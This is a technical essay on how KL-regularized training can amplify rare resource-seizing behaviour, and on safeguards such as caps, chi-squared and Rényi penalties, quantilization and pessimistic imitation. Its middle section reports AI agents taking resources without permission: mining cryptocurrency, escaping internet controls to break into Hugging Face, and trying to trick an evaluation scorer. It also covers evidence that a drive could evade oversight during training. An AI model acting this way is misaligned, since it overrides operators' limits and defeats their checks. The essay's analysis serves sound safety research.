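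Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her was not close to having the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more arrangements of preferences in which the person does harm, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous. Predicting how an AI system will behave requires knowing which values its training is likely to produce, and the theorems do not model training.

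We can see the problem with counting states if we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, both here and in the original argument about shutdown.

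The 2024 working paper adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although designers' choices shape an agent's values. It also objects to treating an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. As evidence that language models are not so foolish, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

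The objections to counting are persuasive, but the exponential tilt does not depend on a count. Replacing shutdown with a million equivalent states would not change the total probability the tilt gives to shutdown, as long as the reference policy's total probability of entering those states and their rewards stayed the same. Turner's 2024 argument does not count reward functions either, since it concerns what training reinforces.

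Thorstad's point that agents have several values is more relevant to a learned drive. In the threshold formula, a scruple against theft is part of c, the value lost in a seizure. If the scruple is worth 5 points however much the agent takes, a haul of one million units still outweighs it once the weight exceeds 7.07 in a million, with τ = 0.1 and a prior probability of one in a billion. But the scruple might grow with the harm. If the model loses h points for every unit it takes, the threshold becomes

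ε = h + τ ln((1 − p)/p)/M

and no longer falls to zero as M grows. With h = 0.001, a drive of 0.0001 points per unit never takes over, because each extra unit makes the plan worse.

The earlier result that a heavy-tailed payoff overwhelms the task depends on V having a limited range. V might not be limited in a model that has learned human values reasonably well, since most people mind a large theft more than a small one. Whether trained models' aversions also grow with the size of the harm is an empirical question, and a single refusal in conversation is not enough evidence to answer it.

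### How a drive could survive regularization

The earlier example with 1% of prompts showed that a behaviour confined to uncommon situations adds little to the average KL divergence. A learned drive could be confined to much rarer situations. Suppose the drive matters in one situation per million, and that in those situations the trained model always seizes resources while the reference policy does so with probability one in a billion. The divergence in each such situation is 20.7 nats, which adds about 0.00002 nats to the average over all situations.

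| Share of situations in which the drive acts | Addition to the average KL divergence (nats) | Expected seizures in 10 million training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.21 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0021 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000002 | 0.01 |

The drive in the third row uses about 0.002% of a shared budget of one nat. It would also fit within a much tighter budget, and a developer monitoring the average would not notice a change in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Yet a model that handles a billion requests after deployment would encounter such situations about 1,000 times.

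A fixed penalty still sets the same threshold weight in every training situation with the same M and p, because a situation's frequency multiplies both its reward and its penalty. When the reward has no resource term, the penalty favours returning to the base probability in each of these situations.

But the pressure to do so is weak. With β = 0.1, each seizure is penalized by 2.07 points. Eliminating a drive that acts in one situation per million would therefore raise the average objective by only 0.000002 points. Improving the average task score by 0.001 points would raise it nearly 500 times as much. Training also has only ten examples to learn from in 10 million runs.

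The behaviour is even harder to correct when the model almost always seizes resources, because the gradient is then tiny. The gradient was also tiny in the earlier calculation with one adjustable number, but there the reason was that seizures were so rare. The penalty may therefore leave the behaviour in place for a long time, even though the optimal policy excludes it.

A drive is easier to remove if it affects behavior in common situations as well as rare ones. Training can then correct it often, and the correction may generalize to the rare situations. Drives that depend on a specific opportunity, such as unexpected access to an administrator account, are the most likely to survive training.

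Neither a KL penalty nor a KL budget covers situations that never occur in training. Suppose the assistant had no permission to transfer credit during training but receives it after deployment. The divergence measured in training is the same whether the model would transfer credit in every later run or in none. What the model does after deployment depends on how its training generalizes. And if the reference model already has the drive, the KL divergence in the relevant situations can be zero. A stronger penalty would then help to preserve the drive.

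### When willingness to shut down survives small changes

A model that behaves safely in one environment might be expected to do so in a similar one. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves conditions under which this holds for one form of not seeking power, reaching shutdown. The paper represents shutdown as a set of safe states that an agent cannot leave.

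Their first theorem covers policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within some tolerance of the best possible value reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that tolerance reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem requires the safe states in the new environment to differ clearly from all other states, in their rewards or in where actions lead.

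This requirement is necessary because of an exception called "playing dead". Gunter and colleagues add a state almost identical to shutdown, except that the agent has a small chance of escaping it. The changed environment can be arbitrarily similar to the original, but nearly optimal policies never reach real shutdown. They compare this with digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments.

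The formal example is weaker evidence of deception than the name suggests. Every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the imitation, so no policy can reach real shutdown from any other state, whatever its goals. The example proves that the theorem needs its condition, but it does not show an agent choosing the imitation over real shutdown.

A small weight on a heavy-tailed payoff can change an environment a lot. At the threshold weight in the one-in-a-billion example, the resource term hardly changes the reference policy's average reward, but it adds 2.07 points to the reward for a seizure. If every reward in the original environment was between 0 and 1, a seizure now earns at least 1.07 points more than anything there. Gunter and colleagues measure the distance between environments by the worst-matched state, with a fixed scaling factor for rewards, so the change is large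 by their measure however rarely the reference policy reaches that state. Their theorem can apply only if even the largest bonus, εM, is small.

The theorem also has no reference policy or KL penalty. Gunter and colleagues suggest using KL divergence to compare base models with models trained by RLHF, but leave this to future work.

Their second theorem fits a learned drive better, because it keeps the policy fixed and changes only its surroundings. The policy is a language model, and each state includes the embedding of its input, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. The theorem limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the embeddings move and the environment's responses change. For small enough changes, the loss per unit of change is less than

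(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × number of safe states

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions among the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. It is close to 1 when the agent may continue for a long time first. With λ = 0.99 and one safe state, the limit is 10,100, so a change of 0.00001 could lower the probability of shutdown by as much as ten percentage points.

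Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a model that can tell a test from real use will have embeddings of the two that are further apart. A drive that responds to a one-in-a-million opportunity presents the same difficulty, because the opportunity may resemble nothing in the tests.

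Reaching shutdown is also a limited form of safety, because an agent can resist for a while or do harm first and still count as safe if it eventually stops. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step would make any environment pass their first definition, with an average of at most N steps before shutdown.

### Resources that models have taken

In 2025 and 2026, developers reported agents that took resources without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on ROME, a model trained to do software and other multi-step tasks, describes a clear case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and their timestamps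 matched episodes when the agent was using tools and running code.

The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted GPU capacity from training to mine cryptocurrency and, in another instance, had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning, but it does not identify a goal that the mining served. The mining could also be explained by an intrinsic drive, imitation of scripts in the training data, or random exploration that the reward did not discourage. The case therefore documents unauthorized resource acquisition, but it does not establish that the mining was an instrumental step or came from an intrinsic drive. It also shows that such behaviour can be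 common enough to appear repeatedly in one training project, unlike the one-in-a-billion behaviour in the example.

The reason for the behavior is much clearer in an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, used credentials they found online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says this was an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation tasks.

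Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

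The agents sought access to pass an evaluation, so this step was instrumental. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the incident as unauthorized resource acquisition, which describes what the agents did and is compatible with that motive. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. This is hard to reconcile with a drive for individual power, although it does not rule out a preference for the group's success.

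The agents' reasoning also bears on Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, but this did not stop them from joining it. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. This evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, those agents made errors, and the investigators could not question the main model involved.

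Even if the model's motive in July was instrumental, the process that Turner describes could still have been under way. OpenAI reports that its research model had trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If runs that exploited this access earned higher rewards, training would have reinforced exploiting it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we cannot tell from the incident whether something the model sought as a means was becoming a goal in itself.

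Broader collections of incidents provide more evidence about conduct than about motive. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR grades how far each agent exceeded its scope and how much it deceived, and 25 cases involve both. The grades do not show whether an agent wanted resources for their own sake or wanted to finish a task, so the collection as a whole establishes neither kind of drive. It also cannot provide a base probability, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its evaluations and relied mainly on public reporting for the rest.

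METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the more serious possibility of agents running inside AI companies without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. This is a judgement about what agents could do, not an observed case of resource acquisition. It also does not identify an intrinsic drive, because "motive" here covers any reason for attempting harmful actions.

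A better test for an intrinsic drive would offer an agent resources that cannot help with its task, for instance after the task is finished. The amounts would have to be large. Suppose a model follows the choice rule above, and its drive is just strong enough to raise the probability of seizing one million units from one in a billion to 50%. Given two otherwise equal options, it would choose the one with 1,000 extra units only 50.5% of the time. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 75,000 choices with the extra units and as many without. With 100,000 extra units, the model would choose that option 89% of the time.

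## Choosing a safeguard: bounding the payoff or changing the penalty

When the bonus for a seizure is above the threshold, the developer can shrink the bonus, strengthen the penalty, replace KL divergence with a measure that is more sensitive to rare outputs, or change how the system selects outputs. The options differ most in what the developer must know about the payoff and the reference policy. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use the one-in-a-billion behaviour with β = 0.1, no lost task reward and a bonus εM of 100 points, which is 48 times the threshold.

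### Capping the bonus

Suppose the scoring program pays at most B points for resources in any run. By the odds formula, the odds of a seizure stay at or below a target η if

B ≤ β ( ln(1/p) − ln(1/η) )

For odds of one in 1,000, B can be at most 0.1 × (20.7 − 6.9), or about 1.4 points. The credit-collecting assistant has a smaller β and a much higher base probability, so for the same target its B can be at most 0.115 points. It earns that much from the first $115 of credit.

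A cap makes M and the tail irrelevant, because all runs above the cap earn the same bonus. The developer needs only β and an upper estimate of p, but that estimate now has to cover every way of reaching the cap. A cap of 1.4 points lets training amplify seizures by a factor of about a million. No cap can make seizures rarer than they are under the reference policy.

The limit has to apply to the whole run, since a cap of 0.1 points per step would still allow 100 points over 1,000 steps. The developer also has to choose between capping the resource term and capping the total reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) supports capping the total. In its PPO experiments, lowering the reward ceiling had a similar effect to raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the training score but improved the win rate. The paper also recommends a reward that rises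 quickly at first and then levels off gradually. A curve that started slowly and then saturated abruptly led to reward hacking later in training.

But if the cap applies to the total reward, a run can earn the maximum by seizing credit instead of doing the job. Suppose the credit-collecting assistant's total reward cannot exceed 1. A run that seizes credit then earns 1 however badly it does the job, the same as a perfect run. The optimal policy divides its runs between successful jobs and seizures in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. If half of the reference policy's runs succeed, seizures make up 0.02% of the optimal policy's runs. If one in 10,000 succeeds, seizures make up half, and if one in a million does, they make up 99%. Capping the resource term separately avoids this problem.

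Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn against clipping when the true goal is heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which clipping would leave with no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Suppose its reward counts at most $1 million of profit or loss per trade. A trade that gains $1 million 99% of the time and otherwise loses $1 billion has an average clipped reward of $0.98 million, but it loses about $9 million on average. Clipping did little harm in Atari games, where researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. The warning does not apply to resources that nobody wants the assistant to collect.

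Capping the training reward doesn't necessarily cap the drive that the model learns. If the bonus stops growing at $115, a model that values every dollar and one that values only the first $115 can earn the same reward, unless the bonus shrinks for amounts above $115.

### Raising the penalty strength

The developer could instead leave the bonus at 100 points and raise β until the odds of a seizure reach the target:

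β ≥ εM / ( ln(1/p) − ln(1/η) )

To keep the odds to one in 1,000, β must be at least 7.2, which is 72 times its original value. The required β grows in proportion to M, so no β is enough for an unbounded, heavy-tailed payoff. A larger β also reduces task performance. A policy that initially succeeds at half its jobs would succeed at nearly all of them with β = 0.1, but at only 53% with β = 7.2. Cohen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a fixed penalty in their chat experiment.

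Applying the penalty selectively can reduce how much it holds back rewards. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators with a KL penalty on only about 10% of each batch, choosing the samples that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. In their toy example, a large β on every sample kept rewards from rising, while a small β caused the outputs to collapse to a few kinds.

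A resource seizure should trigger this check if the other models score only the quality of the work. The developer could then use a very large β on suspicious runs without slowing down the rest. However, the check compares rankings within a batch, so a seizure worth 100 points would look no more suspicious than any other run that moved up as far in the ranking. GARDO also updates its reference model during training, which has the drawback described earlier.

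### Penalizing the probability ratio itself

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π0. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) π(y)/π0(y) − 1

A policy that always seizes resources has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. With a chi-squared penalty of strength β, the optimal probability of a seizure is

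p + p(1 − p) εM/(2β)

as long as this is below one. For a bonus of 100 points it is about 5 in 10 million, whereas the KL optimum seizes resources almost every time. Under the chi-squared penalty, the bonus would have to reach about β/p, or 100 million points, before seizures made up half of all runs.

This protection is much more sensitive to p than the KL threshold is. A thousandfold error in p changes the chi-squared optimum's seizure rate by the same factor. For the credit-collecting assistant, the formula gives seizures in 1% of runs because the behaviour was not very rare to begin with.

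Chi-squared divergence also suppresses rare good behaviour. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a solution earns 1 point. With β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy solves it 96% of the time, but the chi-squared-optimal policy solves it only 0.6% of the time. A developer can lower β to recover the lost learning, but the seizure rate then rises in proportion.

### Rényi penalties and power laws

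Chi-squared divergence is closely related to the Rényi divergences in the training experiments described earlier. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ π(y) ( π(y)/π0(y) )^(α − 1)

At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest average reward under a Rényi budget. If the budget is too small for the policy to produce only the highest-reward outputs, the optimum is proportional to

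π0(y) × max(U(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where t is a threshold that makes the divergence equal the budget. Outputs with rewards below t get zero probability. Above t, the multiplier grows linearly with the reward at order 2 and as a cube root at order 4, instead of exponentially.

The table uses a budget of one nat at several orders. The last column shows which power-law payoffs, where P(X > x) falls as 1/x^a, have a finite average under every policy within the budget.

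| Order of the divergence | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion seizure | Power laws with a bounded average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 5.9% | none |
| 2 | 1 in 24,000 | a above 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.7 million | a above 1.33 |
| Infinite | 2.7 in a billion | a above 1 |

The penalties differ when a policy seizes resources only occasionally. A policy that always seizes them has a divergence of 20.7 nats at every order, so a larger budget rules out nothing.

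Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. It assumes that the reward's distance from its mean exceeds x with probability at most 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ) for some positive θ and K, which they call a sub-Weibull tail. Any policy then gains at most

C ( (2(D + k))^(1/θ) + 2 )

in average reward over the reference policy. C measures the size of the tail, and k is a constant that depends on θ and α. The bound is finite for tails heavier than exponential, where a KL budget allows unlimited reward. But it stays above 2C even when the divergence is zero, so it does not show that a policy near the reference is harmless. And it covers the total reward, so it promises nothing about the task.

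The sub-Weibull assumption excludes every power law, and the lognormal distribution as well, because their tails eventually fall more slowly than exp(−x^θ) for every positive θ. The theorem therefore covers neither of the two heavy-tailed distributions in the background section's table. Their formula for the optimum needs a weaker condition, a finite reference average of |U| raised to the power α/(α − 1). Every order above 1 meets it for a lognormal payoff. For a power law with exponent a above 1, the order must satisfy

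α > a/(a − 1)

The payoff in the background section has an exponent of 2, so chi-squared divergence just misses the condition. An exponent of 1.3, like that of Norway's largest fortunes, requires a divergence of order above 4.3.

When the condition holds, Hölder's inequality gives a usable bound:

E[X] ≤ ( E0[X^(α/(α − 1))] )^((α − 1)/α) × exp( (α − 1)D/α )

With the Pareto payoff, order 4 and a budget of one nat, the average payoff cannot exceed 3.4 units, even if the payoff has no cap. The average under the reference policy is 1.4 units.

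Statisticians who study the worst case near an uncertain model have found the same boundary. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) summarizes a result that, within a fixed Rényi divergence of order α, the worst-case tail of a power law with exponent a is another power law with exponent a(α − 1)/α. The average is finite when this new exponent exceeds 1, which happens exactly when α is above a/(a − 1). Under a KL budget, the worst-case tail is heavier than every power law, falling only as 1/ln x according to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021). With the Pareto payoff and a KL budget of one nat, a policy can exceed a million units in 4.1% of runs, or a trillion units in 2.0%.

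If the payoff is capped, a chi-squared penalty works well even though it does not meet the condition. With the cap M at one million units, a budget of one nat at order 2 limits the average Pareto payoff to 6.1 units, and raising M to a trillion raises that limit by only about two units. By contrast, a budget of one nat of KL divergence allows an average of about 41,000 units at the lower cap. Higher orders also did better in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who did not equalize the overall strength of the penalties.

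### Chi-squared preference optimization

Some developers train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats β ln(π/π0) as the reward, up to a constant. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace this with

β ( π/π0 + ln(π/π0) )

A one-line code change adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty remains because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an output's probability to zero, and the probability ratio then no longer determines the reward.

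If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty can raise an output's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. In the main example, the factor is about 1,000 instead of e^1000, so one run in a million seizes resources. This rate is twice the earlier figure because Huang and colleagues define chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half.

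They also prove that, with n preference pairs, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. A policy that always succeeds at a job the reference policy does correctly half the time has C = 2, while one that always seizes resources has C equal to a billion. The method is therefore guaranteed to compete with policies that the data cover well, without needing enough data to rule out every unusual alternative.

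This guarantee fits the resource payoff poorly because it concerns errors from having too few comparisons and assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward. More data would not correct a bonus that the developer wrote into the reward. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 485 million when rewards span 10 points.

### Penalizing the states that a policy reaches

A policy can take almost the same actions as the reference policy at every step and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The imperfect reward there includes the cost of insulin, so the policy gives slightly less insulin each time, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Similarly, an assistant that is slightly more likely to move a few dollars at each step could accumulate a lot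 of credit.

They therefore penalize differences in occupancy, meaning how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. They assume that the training reward U has a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. Their objective is

E[U] − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²)

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancies and σ is the standard deviation of U under the reference policy. If a policy scores higher on this objective than the reference policy does, its true reward is also higher.

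When the formula is applied to whole runs, with V as the true reward and X independent of V, λ is simply the standard deviation of εX, so the penalty strength matches the particular error in the reward. In the main example λ is 0.0032. For a policy that always seizes resources, √χ² is about 31,600, so the penalty is 100 points and exactly cancels the bonus. A policy that learns to do every job, starting from a success rate of one half, gains 0.5 points and incurs a penalty of only 0.003.

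However, the developer has to know λ. From a sample of 10,000 runs without a seizure, the developer would estimate a correlation of r = 1 and therefore λ = 0, which removes the penalty. For a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, the variance is infinite and no finite λ is enough. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework, in which the penalty strength still depends on r.

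The guarantee also covers only what the true reward measures. Suppose V measures only the quality of the work, and half of the reference policy's runs succeed. The policy that maximizes this objective then seizes resources in about one run in 3,000, because λ is only just large enough to cancel the bonus. Doubling λ reduces this to one in 55,000. Including the harm of a seizure in the true reward would lower the correlation and raise λ.

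Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and estimate the divergence from its output. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength, where higher is better.

| Method | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
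| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

For glucose control, nearly all of the improvement comes from penalizing occupancy, and switching from KL to chi-squared adds little. In a language-model experiment, where penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing action distributions, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. None of these environments has an enormous payoff at tiny probability. The second network could not estimate a ratio of a billion from ordinary samples, because the reference policy's samples would contain no resource seizures.

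### Selecting from the best fraction

As the Rényi order goes to infinity, the exponent in the optimum goes to zero, and every output above the threshold gets the same multiplier. The policy then samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by reward. This is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

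Quantilization multiplies each output's probability by at most 1/q. If the reference policy seizes resources with probability p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most

p/q

With q = 1%, the one-in-a-billion behaviour has a probability of at most one in 10 million, whatever the bonus. A policy restricted to the top 1% also does at most 100 times the reference policy's expected damage. It performs moderately worse on the task than an exponential tilt with the same KL divergence of 4.6 nats. If V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% average 2.67 points above the mean, while the tilt would gain 3.03.

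The developer needs neither M nor β, but the guarantee is weak if p is not small. The credit-collecting assistant would seize credit in 1% of runs at q = 1%, and in every run at q = 0.01%. The system must also rank whole runs. If it picks from the top 1% of actions at each step, the factors of 100 multiply, so the limit after five steps is a factor of ten billion.

A smaller q gives stronger selection but can eventually undo the gain on the task. Lowering q is the same as raising the reward threshold in the selection model that Kwa and colleagues use. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the average of V among the selected outputs returns to its ordinary value. V and X must be independent, V must have a finite mean, and V's tail must be lighter than X's by more than a factor of x. X must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means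 that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, it is almost always because one of them is extreme.

At a very high threshold, the tail of X is so flat that a moderately higher V hardly improves the chance of passing. V therefore keeps its original distribution. The rest of the proof shows that unusually large values of V are too rare to change the average.

The table shows the effect when V is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X is the Pareto payoff with a median of one unit and a weight of 0.01.

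| Fraction kept | Average main reward |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 400,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 200 million | 0.02 |

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. If X is independent of V, X's tail falls faster than every exponential, and V has a finite mean but no upper bound, then the average of V goes to infinity as selection gets stronger. X's tail therefore determines whether a very small q is useful, but the limit of p/q on seizures holds for every tail.

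### Choosing among several answers

Many systems already use a similar method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. It raises the probability of any behaviour by a factor of at most n. With 1,000 answers, the one-in-a-billion seizure has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being returned, however large the bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that under sub-Weibull tails the average reward grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). Under a power-law tail, the reward grows faster, but still slowly. The best of 1,000 draws from the Pareto payoff is typically about 27 units.

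Recent work tries to keep best-of-n from exploiting the reward as n grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the sampled answers to draw from the chi-squared optimum, so the penalty strength can be set separately from the number of answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives another regularized version, whose performance does not fall as n increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a model with Gaussian rewards, that a suitably pessimistic selection rule strictly improves on plain best-of-n.

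Other methods, such as the hacking-threshold algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, use measurements of the true reward to adjust the strength of selection. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) extend the idea to several models. They combine the models' scores using weights fitted on a small set of answers with known true rewards, and a harmful reward model can receive a negative weight. They tested the method on visual questions and mathematics.

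The calibration set can miss a rare extreme payoff. If it contains 100 prompts with 16 answers each, and none of the answers involves a seizure of resources, nothing in the data indicates that the resource term needs a lower weight. A developer could make finding a seizure more likely by adding answers from a trial policy, as with envelope sampling.

### An imitator that asks for help

These methods all limit how much training amplifies a seizure, but none lowers its probability under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy to a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen developed with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

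The imitator considers many possible models of the people it learns from. It keeps a model if that model's current weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. Suppose three models remain and only two actions are available. The models give the first action probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.2, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

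If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so a KL budget measured against the imitator also limits the policy's distance from the demonstrators. An ordinary imitator cannot guarantee this. If the demonstrators never seize resources, the imitator's probability p of doing so is zero, and no finite bonus can make a seizure worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues show that the correct model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times that model's initial weight.

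This is the strongest guarantee here, but nobody can yet apply it. The exact calculation is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal. An ensemble of neural networks might approximate the set of models. Where catastrophe is possible, though, they hesitate to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the data. The condition on α is also demanding. If the correct model is a program of 1,000 bits, its initial weight is 2^(−1000), and an α that small can keep a vast number of implausible models in the set.

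Requests for help are another drawback. The sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time is finite, so requests must become rarer overall, but their total number can keep growing. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies this condition and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The system may also be less capable, because a policy that stays close to human behavior cannot use strategies people would never try.

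### What each safeguard requires

The table compares what a developer needs to know. An upper estimate of p is enough wherever p appears in it, but the seizure rate under a chi-squared penalty is only as accurate as that estimate.

| Safeguard | What the developer needs to know | What the developer can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the resource bonus | p for reaching the cap, and the effective β | M and the tail |
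| Larger β | M, and a rough value of p | the tail below M |
| Chi-squared penalty | M and a good estimate of p | the tail below M |
| Rényi penalty | a lower limit on the tail exponent, and p for the seizure rate | M, if the order is high enough |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | the correlation of U with the true reward and the variance of U, including rare runs | the exact form of the error |
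| Quantilization or best-of-n | p for whole runs | M, β and the tail, for the limit on seizures |
| Pessimistic imitation | that the demonstrators never seize resources, and that the set of models includes the correct one | M, β and the tail |
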